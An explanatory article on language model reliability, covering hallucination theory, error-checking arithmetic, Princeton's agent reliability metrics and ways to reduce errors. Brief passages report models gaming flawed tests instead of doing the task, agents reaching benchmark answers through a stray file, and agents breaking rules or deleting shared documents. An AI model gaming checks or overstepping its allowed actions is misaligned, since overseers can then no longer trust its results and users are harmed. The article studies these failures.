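# Improving Language Model Reliability or Checking the Output: Trade-offs in Dependable Use

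## The two routes to dependable output

A large language model is a program, trained on a very large amount of text, that generates text a word or part of a word at a time. People use such models to answer questions, draft letters, write software and, more recently, carry out whole tasks, such as changing a flight booking. Some of the output is wrong. The model's accuracy, written p, is the share of tasks on which its output is correct. One way to make the output more dependable is to raise p, so that the model makes fewer errors. The other is to leave the model as it is and add a check that catches errors before they do harm.

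In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic invited users of its chatbot Claude to an interview about their hopes and fears for AI, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, reports that unreliability was the most common concern, raised by 26.7% of respondents, against 22.3% for jobs and the economy. The category covers both errors, such as invented facts and false citations, and the "verification burden", the labour of checking answers. The figure needs some care because the respondents already used Claude, and Claude-based software interviewed them and sorted their answers. People also named 2.3 concerns each on average, so for many of them unreliability was not the main worry. Of those who described unreliability as an obstacle to good decisions, 79% had experienced it themselves.

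### Why wrong answers read like right ones

A language model that lacks the answer to a question usually gives one anyway, in the same assured prose as ever. Researchers call a plausible falsehood produced by a model a "hallucination". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace this behavior to the way developers train and test the models.

During pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of examples. Nobody labels the sentences as true or false, so the model learns which strings of words are likely, and it learns what is true only so far as truth leaves a pattern in the text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, contrasts spelling with a pet's birthday. Spelling follows consistent patterns, so spelling mistakes disappear as models grow.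 A pet's birthday follows no pattern, and no amount of text about other pets helps to predict it. The form of a birthday is easy to learn, however, so the model can produce a correctly formatted date in a grammatical sentence without being able to predict the right date.

Kalai and colleagues prove that a model can make errors after pretraining even if every sentence it trained on was true. They also give a rough lower bound on errors for facts without a pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, one should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Deployed systems make such errors too. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to reply only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates. Three chatbots gave three different titles for his doctoral dissertation, all plausible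 but wrong. Models can also fail on questions that don't depend on obscure facts. Asked how many times the letter D occurs in DEEPSEEK, where it occurs once, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials.

Developers then refine the model in a second stage, post-training, which could in principle teach it to decline when the answer is missing. But most of the usual tests award a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or a blank, so a guess can raise the score and never lower it. OpenAI illustrates this with two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

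A language model's answer can be well written and still be wrong, so the quality of the prose is poor evidence of truth. Readers who have learned to distrust clumsy or hesitant writing get little help from that habit. They need either a model that makes fewer errors or evidence from somewhere other than the prose.

### Checks from outside the model

External verification is any check of an output by something other than the model run that produced it. The checker can be a person, a piece of software or another run of a model, as long as it examines the finished answer. A model reviewing its own answer before it finishes does not count.

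The most familiar kind of check is human review, such as when a manager reads a drafted letter to a customer before it goes out. Software tests do a similar job for code. Suppose a programmer has asked for a function that counts the days between two dates. The programmer runs it on pairs of dates whose result is already known. If none of the pairs spans a leap day, a function that ignores leap years will pass.

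A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a mathematical argument written in a formal language. A student who wants to prove a formula for the sum of the first n whole numbers can have a model write the proof in that language, and the checker will reject it if any step doesn't follow. This is the strictest form of checking, but *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) points out that the guarantee covers only the formal statement and depends on the checker working as intended. If the student mistyped the formula, the checker may accept a valid proof of the wrong formula.

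A second language model can also do the checking. For example, a shop might give another model its refund policy and each reply its chatbot drafts, and ask whether the reply agrees with the policy. This is cheap and works on ordinary prose, which tests and proof checkers can't handle. But the second model was developed in much the same way as the first, so it may accept the same wrong answer.

Any of these checks can fail by accepting a wrong output or rejecting a correct one. The pass rate τ (tau) is the share of correct outputs that a check accepts, and the miss rate f is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. Neither rate is useful alone. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on automated checks for AI agents, points out that a worthless check that rejects everything still has a perfect miss rate of zero.

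Uses of a language model also differ in whether a person approves the output before it takes effect. In augmentation someone does, and in automation the output takes effect directly. These terms are important in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which studies agents, meaning language models that act through other software. Reliability in the paper's sense is wider than accuracy and includes how consistent a system is and how bad its failures are. A coding assistant whose suggestions a programmer reads and accepts is an example of augmentation. A customer-service chatbot is an example of automation, and the paper recounts how Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy ruled out. Nobody at the airline read the reply before he did, and he bought a full-fare ticket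 relying on it.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable on its own. In *New Paper*, a blog post on the same research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan give augmentation tools a reliability "discount" because somebody reviews the output. The size of the discount should depend on how many errors the reviewer catches. Automation can also include external verification. For example, a system can run a test suite and install the code if the tests pass, without a human reviewer.

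### How much error gets through

Suppose that a model has accuracy p and that every output goes through a check with pass rate τ and miss rate f. Users see only what the check accepts. The residual error is the share of those accepted outputs that are wrong:

residual error = f(1 − p) / (τp + f(1 − p))

The numerator counts the wrong outputs that pass the check, and the denominator counts all outputs that pass. This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, and it is common in studies of imperfect checks. For example, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) uses the same three quantities to work out how to split a fixed computing budget between generating answers and checking them.

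If p = 0.90, τ = 0.95 and f = 0.20, then 9,000 of every 10,000 outputs are correct, and the check accepts 8,550 of them. The other 1,000 are wrong, and the check accepts 200. Users receive 8,750 outputs, 200 of them wrong, so the residual error is about 2.3%, compared with 10% without the check.

Halving only the model's errors raises p to 0.95, while halving only the miss rate lowers f to 0.10.

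| | Accepted, of 10,000 | Wrong among them | Residual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point (p = 0.90, f = 0.20) | 8,750 | 200 | 2.3% |
| Half the model errors (p = 0.95, f = 0.20) | 9,125 | 100 | 1.1% |
| Half the miss rate (p = 0.90, f = 0.10) | 8,650 | 100 | 1.2% |
| Both (p = 0.95, f = 0.10) | 9,075 | 50 | 0.6% |

Improving the model and improving the check help about equally, and doing both cuts the remaining error to roughly a quarter. Improving the model has a slight advantage because a better model also produces more correct outputs for the check to pass.

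In terms of odds, p = 0.90 means that an output is 9 to 1 likely to be correct. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) shows that a check multiplies those odds by τ/f, where τ is the share of correct outputs the check accepts and f, the miss rate, is the share of incorrect outputs it accepts. Here τ/f is 0.95/0.20, or 4.75, so the odds that an accepted output is correct are 42.75 to 1. This step follows from one line of Bayes' rule and does not depend on the paper's broader claims. Because the model's odds and the check's factor are multiplied together, a buyer has no reason, on this arithmetic, to favour either route as such. If a newer model would halve the error rate, and costs less than a second reviewer who would halve the miss rate, the buyer should move to the newer model. If an afternoon spent writing tests would halve the miss rate, the tests should come first.

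Because the factors multiply, the value of a check depends on the model whose output it checks. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* works through a case from computer security in which only 1% of the proposed findings are correct and the check has a pass rate of 90% and a miss rate of 1%. In this case, 52% of the findings the check accepts are wrong, because wrong proposals outnumber correct ones by 99 to 1. If the same check is used with a model that is right 90% of the time, the residual error is about 0.1%.

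The accuracy of accepted answers is independent of the model's accuracy only if the checker's miss rate is zero. No wrong answer then gets through, and a less accurate model causes longer delays instead of more errors. If the model is right 1% of the time (p = 0.01) and the checker passes 90% of correct answers, each accepted answer takes about 111 attempts on average, which may be tolerable when attempts take little time or compute and a machine does the checking.

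A lower miss rate does not always make the accepted outputs more reliable. The simplest way to lower it is to make the check stricter, but a stricter check usually rejects more correct work too. If a stricter reviewer halves f from 0.20 to 0.10 but also halves τ from 0.95 to 0.475, the ratio τ/f is unchanged. The residual error stays at 2.3%, and fewer than half of the outputs are accepted. The table above assumes that τ stays constant, which requires a check that is better at telling right from wrong, not just stricter.

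### Two assumptions

The claim that the cheaper halving wins rests on two assumptions, and both are open to evidence.

One assumption is that f, the check's miss rate, stays the same when the model improves. Aksu's result relies on this, since it requires the check's mistakes to be independent of the model's. But the errors that a better model avoids may well be the crude ones that any check would have caught, which would make the remaining errors harder to spot on average. Iyengar finds, on three collections of programming problems, that the miss rate of software tests rises with the capability of the model that wrote the code. Human reviewers may add to the effect if their attention falls as errors become rare.

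In the worked example, halving the model's errors lowers the residual error from 2.3% to 1.1% if the miss rate f stays at 0.20. If f rises to 0.30, the residual error is 1.6%, and about half the gain is lost. At f = 0.42, users see the same share of wrong outputs as they did with the worse model. The argument therefore still largely holds if the miss rate rises somewhat, but fails if it doubles.

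The other assumption is that checking takes little time, since the formula counts errors but not hours. At the starting point of p = 0.90, a reviewer reads 10,000 outputs and catches 800 wrong ones, or one in every 12.5. With the better model, at p = 0.95, the reviewer still reads 10,000 but catches only 400, or one in 25, so each error caught takes twice as much reading. The share of false alarms also rises. At p = 0.90 the check rejects 450 correct outputs along with the 800 wrong ones, while at p = 0.95 it rejects 475 correct and 400 wrong, so most rejections are mistakes. These problems matter little when the check is a test suite that runs in seconds, but they matter a great deal when a lawyer has to look up every citation in a memo, because checking can then take as long as writing the memo would have.

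## What reliability means beyond average accuracy

The formula for residual error describes a model only by its accuracy p, but one model can be much safer to use than another with the same p. Suppose an airline tests two customer-service agents on ten kinds of request, five times each, and both get 60% right. The first agent handles six kinds correctly every time and gets the other four wrong every time. The second handles every kind correctly three times out of five. With the first agent, the airline can send the four kinds it gets wrong to staff and let the agent answer the rest. The second agent is equally unreliable on every kind, so the airline must either check every reply or accept that two in five will be wrong.

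Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University argue that developers should report more about an agent than its accuracy. The 2026 conference version of their paper divides reliability into four dimensions, which also recur in safety standards for aviation, nuclear power, cars and other fields where a failure can kill people. A consistent agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task, and a robust one keeps working when a tool fails or a user rephrases a request. A predictable agent can recognise when it is likely to fail, and a safe one does limited harm when it fails. The study does not cover deliberate attacks or whether a model has the right values.

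Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues think this definition doesn't yet fit agents. An agent can get the right result in an unsafe way, so it is unclear what counts as a failure, and nobody can list in advance the tasks and conditions an agent will face. They offer their twelve metrics as a working substitute until someone settles those questions.

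### Repeating a task

To measure outcome consistency, the researchers run each task several times and note the share of runs that succeed, written p̂. The score for the task is

outcome consistency = (2p̂ − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, and so does a task that fails in all five. Four successes out of five give (1.6 − 1)², or 0.36, and three give 0.04. The airline's first agent therefore scores 1 and its second 0.04.

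An earlier version of the formula mistakenly gave zero to every task with mixed results. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the website where the group posts its scores, explains the correction. The range of 30% to 75% in the group's blog post is from before the correction, and the corrected scores run from 0.55 to 0.87. Even the corrected scores are slightly too high. With five runs, a task whose true chance of success is one half scores 0.2 on average, because five runs can't split evenly between successes and failures and often split lopsidedly by chance.

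An agent that always fails can still score well on consistency. The measure pass^k avoids this problem. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) explains that it estimates the probability that k runs of a task all succeed, averaged across tasks. By contrast, pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of the k runs succeeds. If the airline's second agent has a 60% chance of success on every run, its chance of succeeding five times in a row is only 8% (0.6⁵), compared with 60% for the first agent. Its chance of succeeding at least once in five runs is 99%, while the first agent's is still 60%.

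Random failure can be preferable to consistent failure. If a check can recognise a correct output and another attempt is easy to make, the second agent is better, because the airline can discard its failures and try again. Retrying doesn't help the first agent, which fails on the same four kinds of request every time. If the output takes effect directly, as when the agent pays out a refund, a later success doesn't undo the error, so pass^k is the relevant measure. Rabanser and colleagues call the first sort of agent far more manageable, which is true for a user who has no good check and knows which tasks fail.

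The study also measures how much an agent's actions and the resources it uses vary between runs. An agent that uses 1,000 tokens (units of text) on one run and 50,000 on another run of the same task is hard to budget for, and an agent that changes the order of its actions is hard to audit. Variation is sometimes useful, though, such as when a brainstorming tool produces different ideas each time.

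### Confidence as a warning

An agent that warns of its own failures is easier to use than one that doesn't, even if both fail equally often. After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100. Some more refined methods need access to the model's internal probabilities, which companies don't usually offer customers.

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of success. The researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence and compare the two in each group:

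calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b / N) × |ȳ_b − c̄_b|

Here N is the number of answers, n_b the number in group b, ȳ_b the share of that group that is correct and c̄_b its average confidence. Suppose an agent gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 45 (75%) right, then gives 40 answers with 60% confidence and gets 24 (60%) right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.15 in the first group and zero in the second. The weighted gap is 0.6 × 0.15, or 0.09, so calibration is 0.91.

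Discrimination is the ability of the confidence score to rank correct outputs above wrong ones. The researchers take every possible pair of one correct and one wrong answer:

discrimination = pairs in which the correct answer has the higher confidence / all such pairs

If an agent gives confidences of 90, 80 and 60 to three correct answers and 70 and 50 to two wrong ones, there are six ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one. The correct answer has the higher confidence in five of the six pairs, so discrimination is 0.83. Random confidence scores would give about 0.5. This measure is the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC.

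An agent's confidence can be well calibrated but do a poor job of separating right answers from wrong ones, or the reverse. For example, two agents might both be right 70% of the time. Agent A reports 70% confidence in every answer, while agent B reports 95% when it is right and 30% when it is wrong. A's calibration is perfect and B's is 0.875. But A's confidence is the same for every answer, so it can't be used to decide which ones to doubt, while B's separates right from wrong perfectly. The study sums up predictability with the Brier score, which is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. A scores 0.79 and B scores 0.97.

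Poor calibration is also easier to correct for than poor discrimination. If a user knows that answers given with 90% confidence have been right 75% of the time, they can read "90%" as 75%. No such adjustment helps if the agent reports the same confidence for right and wrong answers. Discrimination therefore matters more than calibration for deciding which outputs a person should check.

### Changed conditions and the cost of failure

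The robustness metrics divide accuracy under altered conditions by accuracy under normal ones. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 68% when users rephrase their requests scores 68/80, or 0.85. The study calculates this ratio for rephrased instructions, faults in the agent's tools and changes in the format of its data, and caps each score at 1.

To measure safety, the researchers had another model check the record of each run against a list of rules, such as verifying a customer's identity before opening an account. Compliance is the share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule. When the agent broke one, the severity is 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An agent that breaks a rule in 4% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.5, has a risk of 0.02 (0.04 × 0.5) and a safety score of 0.98.

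Average scores can hide severe failures, so Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score. They describe two file-management agents that both succeed on 80% of tasks. One fails by occasionally misnaming a folder, while the other has twice permanently deleted documents from a shared drive.

### What the Princeton study found

The study tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. It used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. From GAIA, it took 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and run code. It also used the airline tasks from τ-bench, which simulates a customer-service desk and grades the agent on whether the booking database ends up in the right state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton group used only the remaining 26.

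Each agent attempted every task five times. Where possible, the researchers turned off the model's random sampling of words, so any remaining variation came from sources such as load on the provider's servers. They also gave the agents five paraphrases of each task, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users, and made tool calls fail with a probability of 20%.

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years. The overall reliability score, which averages consistency, predictability and robustness, rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, but trends differed considerably across the three dimensions.

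Safety improved most clearly. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku*, a page on a small Anthropic model from March 2024, reports a compliance score of 0.359 on τ-bench, meaning the model broke at least one rule in 64% of tasks. Princeton's *GPT-5.2*, a page on an OpenAI model from December 2025, reports 0.949, or at least one broken rule in about 5% of tasks. Wrong charges and refunds are still the most common violation.

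Most models, old and new, were robust to tool faults and changed formats, but rephrasing the task lowered accuracy more. The tracker's scores for robustness to rephrasing, averaged over both benchmarks, range from 0.96 down to 0.76, so the worst-affected agent lost about a quarter of its accuracy when the task was worded differently.

Outcome consistency improved little, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that a larger model has more ways to attempt a task and so varies more between runs. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Consistency also depends on the task. Princeton's *Agent*, the tracker's page on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from April 2026, gives an overall consistency of 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA.

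Calibration improved clearly in recent models, Anthropic's above all. Discrimination did not follow. It improved on τ-bench, according to the main text, although an appendix adds that most models' confidence there carried no information about which answers were correct. On GAIA it stood still or got worse. Some of the scores in Princeton's *Benchmark*, the tracker's page on GAIA, show how loosely these properties go together:

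| Agent on GAIA | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Best calibrated | 68.5% | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 12.9% | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.73 |

The most accurate of the fifteen agents has the lowest discrimination, not much better than chance. One possible reason is that a more capable model's errors are harder for the model itself to spot, as Iyengar found they are with software tests. If so, an agent's confidence becomes a poorer guide to whether it is right as its errors become rarer. Claude 3 Haiku is as consistent as the leading agents because it fails nearly every task each time it tries.

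These results come from only two benchmarks, one with just 26 tasks, and from one set of supporting software for each. The group also found that agents could reach the answers to GAIA questions in a stray file and on websites that host the benchmark, and blocked that access for the final version. The tracker doesn't cover the strongest models released since May 2026. In June 2026, *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) applied four of the metrics to five coding agents, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, on a benchmark where accuracy had become too high to tell agents apart. It argues that such a benchmark can still separate agents by reliability.

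### Errors over many steps

Small error rates matter more for agents than for chatbots because an agent's task may take many steps, and one wrong step can spoil the result. If each of 20 independent steps succeeds 99% of the time, the whole task succeeds about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 98% of the time. The article *the exponent borrows two things nobody has measured*, from the AI company TinyFish, calculates that at 99% per step, the chance of success falls to about 50% by step 70. It then objects to this calculation because nobody has measured a single per-step rate to put into it.

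The other weak point is the assumption that steps fail independently, which can be wrong in two ways. Failures may cluster in a few tasks. If an agent gets every step wrong on 1% of tasks and every step right on the rest, it succeeds on 99% of steps and completes 99% of tasks. Agents can also notice and repair their mistakes. If an agent that gets 99% of steps right repairs half of its mistakes, its effective success rate is 99.5% per step, and it completes 90% of 20-step tasks.

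Small mistakes can pile up and make later steps harder. An agent with a 99% success rate on each of the first ten steps and 97% on each of the last ten completes only 67% of tasks, and testing single steps from a fresh start wouldn't reveal the drop. Rabanser and colleagues cite Microsoft's Bing Chat, which in 2023 produced invented facts and hostile replies in long conversations until Microsoft limited their length. They consider it an open question how fast errors grow over a long task.

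When a task can be repeated, pass^k avoids some of this guesswork. It is based on whether whole runs succeed, so it already includes the effects of any clustering, repair or decline within a run. It also doesn't require every task to be equally hard, as raising the average accuracy to the power k does. For the airline's two agents, raising the average to the fifth power gives 8% over five runs, which is right for the second agent and far too low for the first.

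### Whether a capable model is reliable anyway

Rabanser and colleagues argue that two models with equal accuracy can fail in quite different ways. They accept that this problem would disappear with perfect accuracy, since a model that is always right is also consistent and can truthfully report full confidence. But they argue that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers will keep designing harder tests.

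The evidence supports the objection more than this reply suggests. On the tracker, the six agents with the highest overall reliability are also the six most accurate, and the rank correlation between overall reliability and accuracy is about 0.88. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites earlier work in which more accurate models also tended to be more consistent on repeated tasks.

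Some of the link between reliability and accuracy is built into the reliability metrics, although the paper describes them as independent of accuracy. Outcome consistency can't fall below (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's accuracy, so a model that is right 99% of the time scores at least 0.96. Claude 3 Haiku fails so often on GAIA that the same formula guarantees it at least 0.55.

A buyer often has to choose between two models of similar accuracy, which can differ greatly in reliability. Two agents on the GAIA page have accuracies of 33.2% and 34.4%. When the researchers injected faults, the first lost 38% of its accuracy and the second lost none. GPT-5.5 is less than six points behind the best-calibrated agent in accuracy but far behind it in consistency. Accuracy would be a reasonable first filter, but it wouldn't reveal either difference.

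In their blog post, Rabanser and colleagues say one reason they could be wrong is that their choice of metrics is partly subjective, though they settled the list before running the experiments. An independent reviewer on PREreview, a site for reviews of papers not yet in a journal, strongly recommends the work but also questions how it measures reliability. The reviewer notes that the overall score weights its parts equally, although a bank and a research assistant would care about different failures, and that it may count the same property twice if the metrics are correlated. The reviewer also doubts the agents' reports of their own confidence and the use of one model to judge how much harm another has done. The review covers the earlier version with 14 models, but the final version keeps the equal weights, the self-reports and the model judge.

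The second reason is that accuracy may become so high that the pattern of the remaining failures no longer matters, though the authors doubt this will happen soon for high-stakes autonomous work. The third is that reliability could be improving quickly even if it is improving more slowly than accuracy. If the trend in the blog post continued in a straight line, agents would reach 100% reliability in about three years. The authors don't believe this projection, because they expect going from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%.

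They are probably right about that, but comparing how fast accuracy and reliability have improved is shaky because the two scores have no common unit. A third of the reliability score is also robustness, which had little room to rise, since even the least accurate agent already has 0.92 on it. Individual metrics make a stronger case for measuring reliability separately, because calibration has improved a great deal while discrimination on GAIA has not.

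## How far errors can be reduced in the model itself

Developers raise a model's accuracy mainly by training it on problems whose answers a program can check, letting it reason longer, and giving it documents to work from. They can also train it to decline questions it would probably get wrong. This reduces the number of wrong answers but doesn't raise accuracy, because an unanswered question still counts as not correct.

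### Training on problems with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as an equation with a known solution or a function with a test suite. The model makes several attempts at each problem, the program scores them, and training adjusts the model to make attempts like the successful ones more likely.

The gains have been largest in mathematics and programming, where such problems are plentiful. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that agents can reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. It attributes a growing share of recent progress to techniques that developers apply after pretraining.

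Progress is slower on tasks whose results a program can't check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, asked models to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of them useful.

A program that checks a model's work may also accept work that doesn't do the job, and a model trained against a flawed test can learn to pass the test instead of doing the task. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, an overview of METR's results, reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes illegitimate. Scores on such tasks overstate accuracy unless someone checks how the model passed.

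### Longer reasoning

A reasoning model generates intermediate steps before its final answer, which lets it use more computing power on a hard question. This helps with the letter-counting errors described earlier. A model receives text in chunks rather than individual letters, so DEEPSEEK arrives as D, EEP, SEE and K. The 2025 preprint on hallucination from OpenAI and Georgia Tech reports that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, counts letters reliably because it first spells the word out.

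Bengio and colleagues find that longer reasoning helps most in mathematics, software engineering and science, and note that leading systems reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad questions. The same systems still have trouble counting objects in a picture, reasoning about physical space and recovering from basic errors in long tasks.

Reasoning can't supply a fact that the model never learned. In the peer-reviewed paper *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested four reasoning models on the 4,326 short factual questions of SimpleQA. The most accurate, Gemini 3 Pro, got 71% right and 28% wrong. GPT-5 got 49% right and 44% wrong.

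### Source documents

Retrieval-augmented generation can supply facts that the model lacks. A search program looks through a collection of documents or the web and copies the most relevant passages into the prompt, and the model answers from them. None of the three chatbots that invented titles for Kalai's dissertation had searched the web, where the right title would probably have been easy to find.

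Suppose an employer sets up a chatbot to answer questions from the staff handbook. The search finds the right passage for 90% of questions, and the model reads that passage correctly 95% of the time, so it gets 85.5% of all questions right and 4.5% wrong. For the remaining 10%, the search finds nothing useful. If the model guesses at those and is always wrong, the total error rate is 14.5%. If it declines to answer them, the error rate stays at 4.5%.

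Much of the benefit of retrieval depends on what the model does when the search fails. The preprint cites several studies in which search reduced hallucinations, but points out that the usual tests still reward a guess after a failed search. Search also doesn't help with errors that aren't caused by missing facts, such as miscounting.

### The lower bound on errors

Cleaner training data would also help, but only to a limited extent, because the theorem of Kalai and colleagues holds even when the training text has no errors. Its proof links writing true statements to the simpler task of telling true statements from false ones.

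Imagine a test in which half the items are true statements from the training distribution and the other half are false statements drawn at random. The model counts as calling an item true if it gives the item a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements. The share of items it gets wrong is its misclassification rate, and its error rate when it generates text satisfies

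error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ (delta), is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it classifies as true and the total probability the training distribution gives them.

The factor of 2 comes from the make-up of the test. False statements make up half of the test in equal shares, so each accounts for 1/(2|E|) of it. If the model calls a false statement true, it gave that statement a probability above 1/|E|, so it generates the statement more than twice as often as the test contains it. If the model calls a true statement false, it gave that statement too little probability. When δ is small, the missing probability can't have gone to statements above the threshold, so nearly all of it falls on false statements below the threshold.

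A question about a birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about 0.5%. A model that misclassifies 10% of the items would have an error rate of at least 19% minus δ. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because if raising or lowering the probability of all the likely statements together would fit the training text better, training will usually make that adjustment.

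The bound matters most for facts that follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many of these a model lacks using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. In this method, the share of a sample that occurs exactly once estimates the chance that the next observation will be new. If 1,000 birthday notices include 200 people who appear only once, the next notice has about a 20% chance of naming someone who isn't in the collection. The model can only guess that person's birthday, and 364 of the 365 possible guesses are wrong.

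This is the source of the 20% in the earlier birthday example. The full theorem also subtracts a term that shrinks as the training data grow. Before subtracting δ, the guaranteed minimum is 18% with 100 million examples and about 8% with 1 million.

The bound doesn't account for every error. It gives no minimum error rate for national capitals, because almost all of them appear many times in the training text, and models rarely get them wrong. But publications also tend to appear repeatedly, and models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this is because neural networks store titles less well than databases do. They also report that experiments by Miao and Kearns largely corroborate the predicted link between hallucinations and facts seen only once.

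### What the bound leaves open

The theorem does not show that a finished product must give wrong answers. A program that used a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. The preprint uses this example to argue against several earlier publications that called hallucinations inevitable.

Such a program is consistent with the theorem because its δ is large, since it outputs "I don't know" far more often than its training text would. Developers can move a model toward this behavior during post-training, when it no longer has to match the distribution of ordinary text. δ measures a different kind of calibration from the agreement between stated confidence and success discussed in the previous section, so a model can often decline to answer and still report its confidence accurately.

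In its plain-language companion to the preprint, OpenAI accepts that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer. This limits p, the share of questions the model gets right, but it doesn't make wrong answers on those questions unavoidable, since a model that can recognise them can decline to answer.

### How grading rewards guesses

On the right-or-wrong tests described earlier, a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten influential benchmarks they examined give essentially no credit for declining to answer. The tenth, WildBench, gives some, but its instructions may lead a grader to score "I don't know" below a passable answer with false facts.

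Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold t and charge t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model has probability c of being right, its expected score for answering is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero exactly when the model's chance of being right, c, is greater than the threshold, t, so the model should answer in that case and decline otherwise. A wrong answer loses 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 (the preprint misprints this as 2) and 9 points at t = 0.9. A model with an 80% chance of being right should answer at the 75% threshold, where it expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, but decline at the 90% threshold, where it expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point.

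Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea in exams. The newer proposal is to state the penalty in the question, and to do this in the main benchmarks, not just in specialised hallucination tests. Without a stated penalty, a model that declines to answer when unsure and one that guesses may each suit some use, and the score depends on which use the grader had in mind.

Kalai and colleagues tested how the choice of scoring affects a simple method for reducing errors. Each model answers the question twice, a separate run compares the two answers, and the system declines if they disagree. This comparison is already a form of external verification. The results below are for SimpleQA questions that don't mention the scoring. The shares of wrong and declined answers were calculated from the published scores by subtraction.

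| Model | Right / wrong / declined, one answer | Right / wrong / declined, with comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% / 28% / 1% | 61% / 9% / 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% / 44% / 7% | 42% / 14% / 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% / 47% / 4% | 36% / 15% / 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% / 30% / 33% | 34% / 20% / 46% |

The comparison removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from Claude Opus 4.5. It also lowered the accuracy of all four, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the scoring, a version of the method improved every model's score at every penalty for wrong answers, including zero. Without it, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

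*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, a 2025 paper, makes the same case against right-or-wrong grading and adds that post-training can reward a confident, wordy style regardless of accuracy. Neither paper measures how much of the remaining error this grading causes. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that hallucination rates have fallen substantially, and this happened while most leaderboards still counted only correct answers. They also concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model that declines appropriately when told the penalty for a wrong answer may not do so in ordinary use.

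### Training a model to decline

The same scoring can be used in training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) adds a reward for "I don't know" to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and declining 0.5, the model scores highest by answering only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. In the paper's experiments, a moderate reward for declining significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

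If the reward for declining to answer is too large, the model learns to decline everything. Every attempt then earns the same score, so there is no better attempt to reinforce. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) is about collapses in this kind of training and how to repair them.

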